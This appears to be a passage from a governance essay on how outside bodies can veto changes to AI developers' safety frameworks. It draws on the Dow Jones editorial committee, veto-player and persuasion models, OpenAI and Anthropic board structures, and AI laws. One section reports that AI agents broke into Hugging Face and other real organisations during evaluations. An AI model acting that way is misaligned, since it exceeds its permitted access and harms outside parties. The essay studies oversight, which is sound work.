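The owner had a strong case. The government had imposed the conditions mainly because Murdoch would control so many newspapers, and newspapers mattered much less by 2022. The independent directors' support is harder to interpret. They may have concluded that the protections were no longer necessary, or they may have come to share the company's view. Either way, the protection lasted 41 years, and the company had to make a public request and wait a year to end it.

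### Dow Jones

Murdoch's News Corporation faced similar demands when it bought Dow Jones in 2007. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, first proposed giving five directors from outside News Corporation the sole right to hire and fire the top editors, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Murdoch refused to let the family control such a committee. He said he could not spend $5 billion of shareholders' money and "not be able to run the business", as quoted in Fortune's *Inside the Wall Street Journal's editorial shuffle* (2008).

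The compromise was an agreement between News Corp, Dow Jones and a special committee of five people independent of both companies and both families. The agreement named the first members, and the committee chose their successors. News Corp had to approve each choice but could not unreasonably refuse, and the appointment stood if it did not object within ten business days.

The committee had to approve the appointment or removal of the *Journal*'s managing editor, its editorial page editor and the managing editor of Dow Jones Newswires. It also had to approve changes to their authority, which included all news decisions. News Corporation kept the final say on budgets and on the use of the brand. The consent requirement covered changes to an editor's job that could amount to *constructive termination*, which means making the job so much worse that the editor is in effect dismissed.

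The first conflict came less than five months after the purchase closed, when Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned on 22 April 2008. Earlier that month, his superiors had told him they would prefer to choose their own editor, according to an article summarised by Talking Biz News. The committee learned of his resignation only afterwards and complained that this "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", Talking Biz News reported.

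Commentators disagreed about whether News Corporation had broken the agreement. CJR argued that the agreement did not explicitly cover an editor who accepted money to resign after losing much of his authority. But the clause on constructive termination gave the committee at least an arguable case. In the company's defence, an editor is free to leave, and a committee cannot force two people to work together when neither wants to.

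The committee concluded in its report that there was "no practical way to 'unresign' Brauchli" (quoted in Poynter, 2011). It said it would use its power over the choice of a successor, and then approved Robert Thomson, the *Journal*'s publisher, whose handling of the departure it had just criticised. Poynter noted in July 2011 that the committee had not spoken publicly since May 2008. This silence could mean that the editors had no complaints, or that the committee was no longer much of a check.

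### How the three arrangements compare

The three bodies had different combinations of appointment rights, money, information and clearly defined powers.

| | Ben & Jerry's | Times Newspapers | Dow Jones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over appointments | Independent directors nominated successors; new rules later made three of them ineligible | Serving independent directors had to approve new ones | Committee chose successors; News Corporation could object on reasonable grounds |
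| Money to litigate | Unilever paid legal costs for two named people, on a few clauses only | Less important, because the company owed its promises to the government | News Corporation had to fund enforcement and pay the committee's costs after a breach |
| Knowledge before decisions | Directors reviewed the annual business plan | Editors could bring disputes to the directors | Access to company records on request, but no explicit right to advance warning of a resignation |
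| Clarity about consent | Four listed areas and a broad responsibility for the mission | A minister later found the roles unclear | Detailed list, but a dispute over resignations |

#### Appointments

All three bodies had considerable control over their own membership, which should have made them hard to capture. This was not enough at Ben & Jerry's, because the new rules disqualified directors whom the owner could not remove. The Dow Jones agreement protected its committee better. The members judged who was independent, disagreement with their decisions was not a ground for removal, and changing the committee's powers required the consent of the company and four of the five members. If an AI developer gave a trust a veto over its safety framework, it should also require the trust's consent to new rules on who can be a trustee, how long trustees serve and how many there are.

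#### Money to litigate

The Dow Jones committee had by far the strongest legal position. It could ask a court to enforce its decisions, hire its own lawyers and investigators, and recover its costs if News Corporation broke the agreement. Yet it chose not to fight over Brauchli, while the Ben & Jerry's directors fought for years with a much weaker right to sue.

Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue at Unilever's expense if it violated the Ben & Jerry's agreement. The actual clause was much narrower. It covered matters such as employee benefits, Ben & Jerry's presence in Vermont and a fund for suppliers with a social purpose, but not the board's authority over the mission. An AI developer's trustees could face the same problem if the public believed they had strong powers but the trust deed gave them no right to enforce a veto. A legal budget would help them only if they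 had that right and were willing to use it.

#### Knowledge of decisions

A body with a veto has to hear about a decision in time to block it. The Dow Jones committee could inspect almost any record, but it did not know it needed to ask. Once Brauchli had agreed terms and left, refusing consent would have achieved little.

If management is late in telling a committee about a change to a safety framework, this matters less when the change needs the committee's consent, because management then delays its own change. The consent requirement would not help if the developer had already released a model under the looser rules.

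#### Clarity about what needs consent

Resignations caused trouble in all three cases. Evans and Brauchli both left after pressure from above. News Corporation said Brauchli had resigned, and Unilever said the same of Ben & Jerry's chief executive. A company can easily avoid a veto that covers only formal dismissals. An AI developer might similarly avoid a veto by letting a safety commitment expire, or by putting an acting official in charge of the policy after the trustees have rejected the permanent candidate.

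A broad mandate closes such gaps but makes overreach more likely. Directors who choose their own successors and answer to no voters can gradually extend a "social mission" to almost any subject, while the owner bears the financial cost. Trustees with a veto over anything affecting "safety" could use it against a customer or product they disliked for other reasons. A developer could reduce the risk of both gaps and overreach by requiring consent for a list of changes and any other step with substantially the same effect, and by naming someone neutral to decide quickly whether a disputed step is covered. The Dow Jones agreement made its committee's decisions on such disputes final, which protected the editors but gave the owner little recourse if the committee went too far.

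## When several vetoes amount to one

The guardians of Ben & Jerry's, the two *Times* newspapers and Dow Jones all had some control over their own membership. That control matters because a veto protects little if the company can fill the body that holds it with people who agree with management. Even if the company doesn't try to do this, bodies that share members, money or outlook tend to reach the same decisions, so three vetoes may protect a safety framework hardly better than one.

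### The absorption rule

Under Tsebelis's *absorption rule*, a new veto player changes nothing if its position lies within the range of the existing veto players' positions. In the earlier three-body example, the board was at 4 and the outside party at 8, so the committee at 6 made no difference.

When policies lie on a single scale from lax to strict, a body prefers a looser proposal to the current framework only if its ideal point is closer to the proposal. If this is true of the strictest body, it is true of all the others, so they all accept the proposal. Likewise, if the laxest body prefers a stricter proposal, so do all the others. Only the laxest and strictest bodies therefore determine which changes can pass. With two issues, a new body blocks no additional changes if its ideal point lies within the area enclosed by the others' ideal points.

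If the outside party is removed and the committee moves from 6 to 4.2, the committee will accept replacing a framework at 7 with anything between 1.4 and 7. The board proposes 4 and gets it, as if it had decided alone. When the committee was at 6, the board could get only 5.

The rule does not completely absorb a committee at 4.2, because the only other veto player is at 4. The committee would still block a move from 4.2 to 4, for instance. But wherever the framework starts, the committee's veto never leaves it more than 0.2 points stricter than the board alone would have made it. The company could then create five more committees with ideal points between 4 and 4.2 without changing any outcome.

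### Bodies that tend to decide together

Congruence also weakens the approval model, which assumed that each body judges independently. Suppose instead that the bodies decide as one with probability *r*, and independently the rest of the time. If each body alone approves an unjustified loosening with probability *c*, the chance that all *n* bodies approve it is

*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *c*ⁿ

The formula for justified changes is the same, with *g* in place of *c*. The table keeps the earlier values *c* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.9 and sets *r* to 0.6, again only as an illustration.

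| Bodies that must consent | Unjustified loosenings that pass, if independent | Unjustified loosenings that pass, if *r* = 0.6 | Justified changes that pass, if independent | Justified changes that pass, if *r* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 81% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 35% | 72.9% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 32.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |

At least 30% of unjustified loosenings still pass no matter how many bodies the developer adds, because the bodies act as a single body 60% of the time and approve half of the loosenings they see in those cases. Two independent bodies let through only 25%, so they protect the framework better than any number of bodies this closely linked.

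Linked bodies also block fewer justified changes. In this model, *r* reduces the benefit and the harm of an extra veto by the same proportion, so if only errors matter, a third body that was worth adding without the link is still worth adding with it. But each review still takes just as much time and money, and several approvals may give outsiders more confidence than they should have.

Making the bodies more independent can help more than adding another one. If *r* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, two bodies let through 30% of unjustified loosenings. With *r* at 0.6, even an unlimited number of bodies would let through 30%.

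### Where congruence comes from

The most visible cause is shared membership. A director who approves a change on the safety committee will usually approve it again when the full board votes.

Bodies with different members may still depend on the same person. If a chief executive picks both the directors and the safety committee, both will probably be made up of people whose judgement the chief executive trusts. The power to remove members or refuse them another term influences them for longer than the power to appoint them, because they have to keep it in mind throughout their time in office. As Anthropic explained when it introduced its trust, stockholders in an ordinary company elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. All of this gives directors reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first.

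Large shareholdings can give people the same financial interest even if nobody can dismiss those people. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had at least 241 million shares at the end of September 2026, counting some options and stock awards, according to prospectus figures published by Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, a 1% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $200 million.

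The prospect of a job can have a similar influence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. This does not show that he had been lenient as a trustee, but trustees who hope for a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with management. A developer could remove that reason by barring trustees from paid work at the company for several years after they leave.

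Social ties are harder to regulate. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Hwang and Kim looked for links, such as a shared university or military service, between chief executives and directors at large American companies. They found that 87% of the boards were independent by the usual financial and family tests, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. The boards that were independent in both senses paid chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor performance.

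Finally, an appointer can choose members who already share their views. The appointer then has no need to pressure them, and the influence is hard to detect because the members are sincere. A rule against financial conflicts would not exclude a trustee who has always believed that the company should stay at the frontier whatever its rivals do.

#### Directors appointed under a sitting chief executive

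In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen tested the effect of board appointments at large American companies. They defined *co-option* as the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. A second measure gave more weight to co-opted directors who had served longer, since their influence may grow with time.

Boards with more co-option were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. They also paid chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to results, and their companies invested more. The share of directors who were formally independent and had joined before the chief executive was a better predictor of how well a board monitored management than the usual measure, the share of all independent directors.

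It is hard to be sure that co-option caused these differences. Long-serving chief executives have more co-opted boards simply because older directors retire, and they may also differ in other ways. The study measured dismissals, pay and investment, so its relevance to safety policy is indirect. But a director who is reluctant to dismiss a chief executive will probably also be reluctant to reject that person's proposal to loosen a framework.

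The measure works poorly at a company whose founder still runs it. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began in 2021, so every other director counts as co-opted, including those the trust elected. For such a company, it is more useful to ask who actually chose each director.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the company that develops its models. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the foundation's board had eight members: Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. The company's board consisted of the same people except Kolter. He chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

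Suppose a looser safety framework needed a majority on both boards, and every director who sits on both voted the same way each time. If five of the seven company directors approved it, those five would also be a majority of the foundation's eight. The foundation's board could block a change the company's board had approved only if the company's directors had split four to three and Kolter sided with the three. The two vetoes would therefore amount to little more than one.

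Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, one of them the SSC's chair. Adding the second would not change the result much, because the same five company directors would still have a majority on a foundation board of nine.

The SSC could be a stronger check despite its overlap with both boards. The four company directors who were not on the committee could approve a change over the objections of the other three. If the change also needed the committee's consent, and the committee decided by simple majority, any two of its four members could block the change even if the company's board had approved it. However, the SSC is a committee of the foundation, so the foundation's board could presumably weaken this check by changing the committee's membership.

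The directors also had a common history. Six of the foundation's eight had joined in or after the November 2023 deal that brought Altman back as chief executive, though this does not make them loyal to him. Only D'Angelo had been a director before Altman first became chief executive.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two special shares now determine who sits on its seven-member board (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The trust elects its four directors through the single Class T share, and the seven co-founders hold the single Class F share through Founder LLC.

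The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so public investors, who buy Class A shares with one vote each, cannot outvote its holder. The draft prospectus named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, for two of those three seats and left the third open, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

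Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. While all seven remain, any four can therefore choose three of Anthropic's directors. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Such a deadlock would give outside investors much more influence over those three seats.

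#### How Anthropic chooses its trustees

Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect new trustees, and may not have a financial interest in the company. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. The other trustees were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn reported that one seat was vacant.

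This method makes the trustees less dependent on management than an ordinary board committee is. But the company chose the first trustees, and they may have preferred successors who resembled them. Because terms are short, a trustee who often disagrees with the others can also lose the seat within a year.

Outsiders cannot fully check how free the trustees are in choosing directors. In October, the blogger loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

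#### How much a trust veto would add

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, but giving it a separate veto over the safety policy would be redundant only if those four always voted as the trustees wished. If the board decides by simple majority, the other three directors can pass a change the trustees oppose by persuading just one of the four.

In the earlier example, suppose the framework is at 7, the three founder-elected directors are at 4, and the trust's four are at 5, 6, 6.5 and 7. The director at 5 prefers 4 to 7, so a loosening to 4 passes by four votes to three. If the trust had its own veto and an ideal point of 6, it would accept nothing below 5. Its veto would therefore block the loosening to 4, which the board would have passed even though the trust elected a majority of its directors.

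Vacancies weaken the trust's influence further. One of its four board seats was vacant from May 2026 until at least 7 October, leaving three trust directors and three others. loops found that under the company's charter at that time, the chief executive could ordinarily break a tie. Amodei could therefore have loosened the policy with the votes of the two other non-trust directors, even if all three trust directors opposed the change.

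Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both hold seats that the trust fills, while Daniela Amodei sits on the nominations and governance committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Nasdaq would normally require the nominations committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls, and the trust's power over the board puts Anthropic in that category. This exemption allows Amodei, an executive, to help oversee nominations. If Anthropic required consent from the board, the trust and the safety committee, the trust could remove a majority of the board and both current members of the safety committee.

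### Why some congruence is useful

A body that shares nothing with a company's leaders may not last. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the board reinstated him within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Ganghof and Eppner's study of second chambers similarly suggested that strict vetoes survive more easily when the two chambers have much the same party composition.

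The threat can also come from investors. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure prevented a successful share sale, they would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

Too little congruence also makes a policy harder to improve. If the outside party in the three-body example moved from 8 to 10, the core would grow from 4–8 to 4–10. A framework at 9, which all three bodies once agreed to loosen, could then no longer change. Anthropic made a related argument for giving its trust power in stages, saying that a young company often works best with simple governance and few parties to satisfy.

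These are good reasons to choose members who accept the company's mission and understand its work, but not to make them dependent on management. Suppose two bodies always agreed about justified changes but made independent mistakes about unjustified ones. With the same numbers as before, they would approve 90% of justified changes and only 25% of unjustified loosenings. If their judgments of justified changes were also independent, they would stop the same share of bad changes but approve only 81% of the good ones. No actual appointment rule can separate the two kinds of agreement this cleanly. But when the evidence changes, members who agreed because they had read the same evidence can change their minds more freely than members who fear losing their seats.

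### A checklist for counting effective vetoes

1. List the bodies whose refusal would keep the old framework in force. Leave out those that only advise or can only reverse a change afterwards.
2. Write down each body's members and the majority it needs. Then work out which groups of people could pass a loosening through every body. A body adds nothing if the same groups could do so without it.
3. Repeat the count with any vacant seats left empty, and check who breaks ties.
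4. Find out who appoints, reappoints and can remove each member. If one person or group can replace most of the members of two bodies, count the two as one.
5. Look for shares, fees, donations and likely future jobs that give members of different bodies the same financial interest.
6. Describe a plausible loosening that this body would refuse and all the others would accept. If nobody can think of one, the others have probably absorbed its veto.
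7. Check whether the body has ever refused something that another approved. A clean record is only weak evidence of congruence, because management may have dropped proposals that it expected the body to reject.

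## How management's control of information weakens a veto

Even trustees who owe nothing to the chief executive usually learn what is happening at a company from the chief executive's staff. The staff run the tests, write the reports and decide when to send them. If the trustees cannot check a proposal for themselves, they may approve changes they would have refused with better information.

### Formal and real authority

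*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best, and the subordinate recommends one. The superior picks the project she prefers if she has learned enough, but if she has learned nothing, she approves the recommendation because picking blindly could be much worse. In that case, the subordinate has real authority without the right to decide.

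Suppose a safety committee independently works out the best policy 20% of the time, and management does so 90% of the time. The committee then gets its own choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only management knows enough, so its recommendation goes through. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing changes.

When a superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent, the superior has less time to investigate, and real authority shifts towards the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. An AI developer could put its trustees in the same position by sending them a long new framework a few days before a release.

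However, one assumption of the model is that the subordinate's recommendation is at least somewhat good for the superior. A committee that doubts this about management's proposal can keep the existing policy, which gives management a reason to provide evidence. Closer supervision also gives a subordinate less reason to investigate, because the superior is more likely to overrule them. A committee that often overrules management may therefore get less carefully researched proposals.

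### Why a strict board may hear less

Boards both advise and monitor chief executives, and they need information for both. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a chief executive who wants good advice but dislikes interference. Sharing more information with the board improves its advice but also helps it overrule the chief executive. If the board is too independent, the chief executive withholds information. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that monitors less, because the chief executive will tell it more.

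A veto weakens this apparent case against making trustees independent of management. If trustees refuse every loosening of the policy that lacks good evidence, management has to share information to get what it wants. The problem remains for matters on which management needs nobody's consent, such as an accident during testing or growing doubts about an existing safeguard. A chief executive might reasonably expect that telling strict trustees about these would only bring trouble.

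Adams and Ferreira suggest separating the roles of advising and monitoring management, as some European countries do by giving companies two boards. The chief executive can then speak openly to the advisers without helping the monitors. Anthropic combines the roles, because its trustees advise on changes to the safety policy and must approve some Risk Reports. Separating them would mainly improve the advice, and the body with the veto would still need its own sources of information.

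### How an honest test can mislead

Management can also influence a committee by choosing what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result to a judge. The same reasoning applies to management and a safety committee.

Suppose the committee thinks a proposed loosening has a 30% chance of being safe, and it approves only if that chance is at least 50%. Without more evidence, it refuses. If management ran a perfect test, the committee would approve only the safe proposals, or 30% of the total.

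Management can get more proposals approved by using a less accurate test, which always passes safe changes but also passes unsafe ones with probability 3/7. Out of 100 proposals, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A proposal that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for the committee to approve it. The committee approves 60 proposals, half of them unsafe, although management has not lied. This happens even if the committee knows exactly how the test works and why management chose it.

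This test does not make the committee's decisions more accurate. The committee decides correctly on 70 of the 100 proposals, approving 30 safe ones and refusing 40 unsafe ones, but it would also have been right on 70 if it had refused all 100 without looking at them.

A stricter committee forces management to choose a better test. If the committee's prior is *p* and its approval bar is *t*, management can get at most *p*/*t* of its proposals approved.

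| Approval bar | Chance that an unsafe change passes the test | Proposals approved | Share of approvals that are unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3/7 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2/7 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1/7 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1/21 | 33.3% | 10% |

In this example, a higher bar blocks no safe changes, because management can always design a test good enough to meet it. Real tests may not be good enough. If the best available test passed a tenth of unsafe changes, a change that passed would have only an 81% chance of being safe, and a committee with a bar of 90% would refuse every change. Anthropic's experience with biological tests, which showed neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, suggests that the best available test could be too weak to meet a committee's bar.

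Making management disclose its results does not solve the problem. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the persuader publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. The committee does worse still if it does not know which tests management has run. Suppose management secretly runs the 3/7 test twice and reports only a pass. If the two runs err independently, an unsafe change has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The committee would then approve 77% of proposals, and 61% of those would be unsafe.

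#### Persuading several bodies at once

Adding vetoes adds little protection if every body asks the same question. In that case, Bardhi and Guo (2018) found in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, a persuader who needs everyone's approval does as well as if only the strictest body had a vote. If three bodies had approval thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, management would design its test for the third and get 40% of its proposals approved, with or without the other two.

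Additional vetoes constrain management more if the bodies judge different questions and see separate evidence. Suppose the committee asks whether a new framework protects models well enough against theft, and the trust asks the same about misuse. Each answer is independently "yes" with probability 0.3, and each body approves only if the evidence raises that probability to at least 0.5. If management gives each body a separate test of its own question, each approves 60% of proposals, so both approve only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

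Management can get more proposals approved with one combined assessment. It can recommend approval whenever the answer to at least one body's question is "yes", and in 9/49 of the cases where both answers are "no". Given a recommendation to approve, each body would see a 50% chance that the framework is good enough on its own question, and both would approve 60% of proposals. A developer that wants strong vetoes should therefore have each body's question assessed separately.

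Bardhi and Guo also found that a persuader who does not need unanimity can in some cases guarantee approval by privately showing voters different evidence. A committee that decides by majority can guard against this by ensuring all its members see the same documents.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a 2024 interview that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said Altman, the chief executive, had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

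*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives two more examples. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to the still unreleased GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. The first example is especially relevant to a system of several vetoes, because a body that wrongly believes another has consented may see no reason to investigate.

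Some former officials repeated or added to these claims under oath in May 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that another former director, Tasha McCauley, described concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work.

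Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also reportedly testified that he once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Futurism's *Under Oath*). This shows how someone can get around a required review by convincing a colleague that it doesn't apply, though it would not prove that Altman meant to mislead her.

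Altman denied the general accusation. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", DW reported. He has also said that he did not benefit from the fund. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner in 2024 by citing a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal. The firm had concluded that the board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

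Taylor's answer addresses why the directors dismissed Altman, but not whether he had given them accurate information. Toner and McCauley noted that the review was not available to employees, the press or the public. But both have an interest in defending the dismissal, and Musk runs a competing company. The ChatGPT claim is among the best supported, since Toner has repeated it under oath and Taylor's statement did not dispute it. It may also be one of the less serious, because a board does not need to hear about every product launch. The claims about safety approvals matter more for a veto.

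### What oversight bodies knew in 2026

Sometimes management cannot inform a board because management itself does not know what has happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It is unclear when OpenAI told its board or its Safety and Security Committee.

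The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. It is unclear when Anthropic's board and trustees learned of the breaches, so the delay in disclosure is not evidence that management hid anything from them.

Anthropic's safety policy does not necessarily require the company to warn the trust promptly about an accident. The company promises to brief the trust regularly on matters related to its Risk Reports, including tests of its models. It also promises to notify the board promptly if it confirms a staff report of a policy breach that involves a material safety risk. That promise does not mention the trust, and an accident may not involve a breach.

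### How to keep a consenting body informed

#### Information rights

Directors of a Delaware company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, can inspect its books and records for purposes reasonably related to their role. An outside party with a veto has no comparable right unless a law, a contract or the company's own rules grant one. A developer that gives an outside party a veto should therefore also give it access to records.

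A right to inspect records is less useful when its holders do not know what to ask for. The committee that oversaw Dow Jones could inspect almost any record, yet it learned of an editor's resignation too late. Adams and Ferreira similarly argue that it is difficult for directors to punish a chief executive for withholding information if they do not know what they are missing.

It would help if management had to report, within a fixed time, events such as failed tests, security breaches and exceptions to normal reviews. The rules could also let a body withdraw its consent if management had left out something important, so management would risk losing the policy change by hiding bad news. The rules would need to exclude trivial omissions, or opponents could use minor gaps to reopen every decision.

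#### Staff and a budget

A committee with its own experts can run tests that management did not choose, but a weak second test may achieve nothing. Suppose 30% of proposed changes are safe, and the committee's test passes all of them but catches only half of the unsafe ones. Management could respond by loosening its own test to pass every safe change and 6/7 of the unsafe ones. If the two tests erred independently, the committee would still approve 60% of proposals, and half of those would be unsafe.

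In this example, the committee benefits only if its own test passes fewer than 3/7 of unsafe changes. If the test passed 20% of them, the committee would approve 44% of proposals, and about a third of those would be unsafe. A budget can pay for experts to design such a test, but the experts would also need access to unreleased models, which only the developer can provide.

#### Direct access to employees

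According to Toner, two OpenAI executives began describing their experiences with Altman to the board in October 2023 and sent it screenshots and documents. She also said that many employees were afraid to criticise him, so a board cannot rely on people volunteering what they know. Employees also do not always side with the board, as OpenAI's staff showed when they threatened to leave in November 2023.

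Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. The policy guarantees a director among the recipients only for reports about the officer's own conduct. It makes no similar promise for reports about the chief executive, and it does not name the trust as a recipient. Letting staff report directly to a trustee would close both gaps with little downside.

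#### Unredacted reports and outside review

Anthropic promises to share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if management had left something out. It also sends the underlying report and comments from staff to the board and the trust, but ordinarily only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision.

When a report goes to external review, Anthropic removes only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, so they can object if management chose a poor test. They can publish their criticisms if they do not reveal confidential information. But Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise, so it is possible that no reviewer sees the whole report.

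The review may also finish too late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for their public comments within 30 days of receipt. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, the comments could arrive 37 days after the board and the trust receive the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. Until then, trustees whose approval is required could refuse to vote before reading the review.

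#### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a company can see more than the company's finished reports. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its competitors did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge.

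Embedded evaluators could uncover hidden tests, because they might notice that management had run a test twice or abandoned one that gave bad results. They could also hear about accidents while engineers were still investigating them. But they would depend on the company for access, and they might become less critical of colleagues they saw every day. Staff might also avoid writing down their doubts if they knew an outsider could read them.

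Outside evaluators or auditors can make another body's veto more effective even if they have no veto themselves. To do so, they mainly need to be able to report directly to that body, without management editing their findings first. If management could end their access at will, they would have a reason to soften those findings. A developer could avoid this by letting the trust choose the evaluators and requiring the trust's consent to remove them.

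## Which outside party could hold a veto

An outside party can veto changes to a safety framework only if a law or contract gives it that power. Several laws require AI developers to tell outsiders about changes, and OpenAI has made further promises to two state attorneys general. None of these arrangements clearly lets an outsider block a developer from loosening its framework.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

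The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer must publish and justify a change within 30 days only if the change is a "material modification". The law does not define this term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so developers will probably be the first to judge which changes count.

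Developers must comply with their frameworks, so the state can seek a penalty from one that skips a promised safeguard. But a developer can avoid the penalty by first removing the safeguard from its framework. Suppose it does this on 1 March and releases a model without the safeguard the next day. It must publish a summary of the model's risks with the release, but it has until 31 March to explain why it changed the framework.

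The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a shorter deadline. Signatories must record how and why they changed a framework and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its permission to change a framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53 and also relies on publication.

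Auditors usually check whether a developer follows its framework. Requiring audits or registering auditors gives them a veto over changes only if the law also delays a change until they approve it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law left the audits out. Illinois has an audit law, and early versions of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, proposed state-designated certifiers and a public register of AI auditors.

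Voluntary agreements also don't require consent. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets the sixteen companies that signed it change their approach if they publish their reasons. The companies also agreed to set risk thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", which is at most consultation.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether its controls are "operating as intended" (accord text quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the controls, receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company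 fixed any problems.

The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

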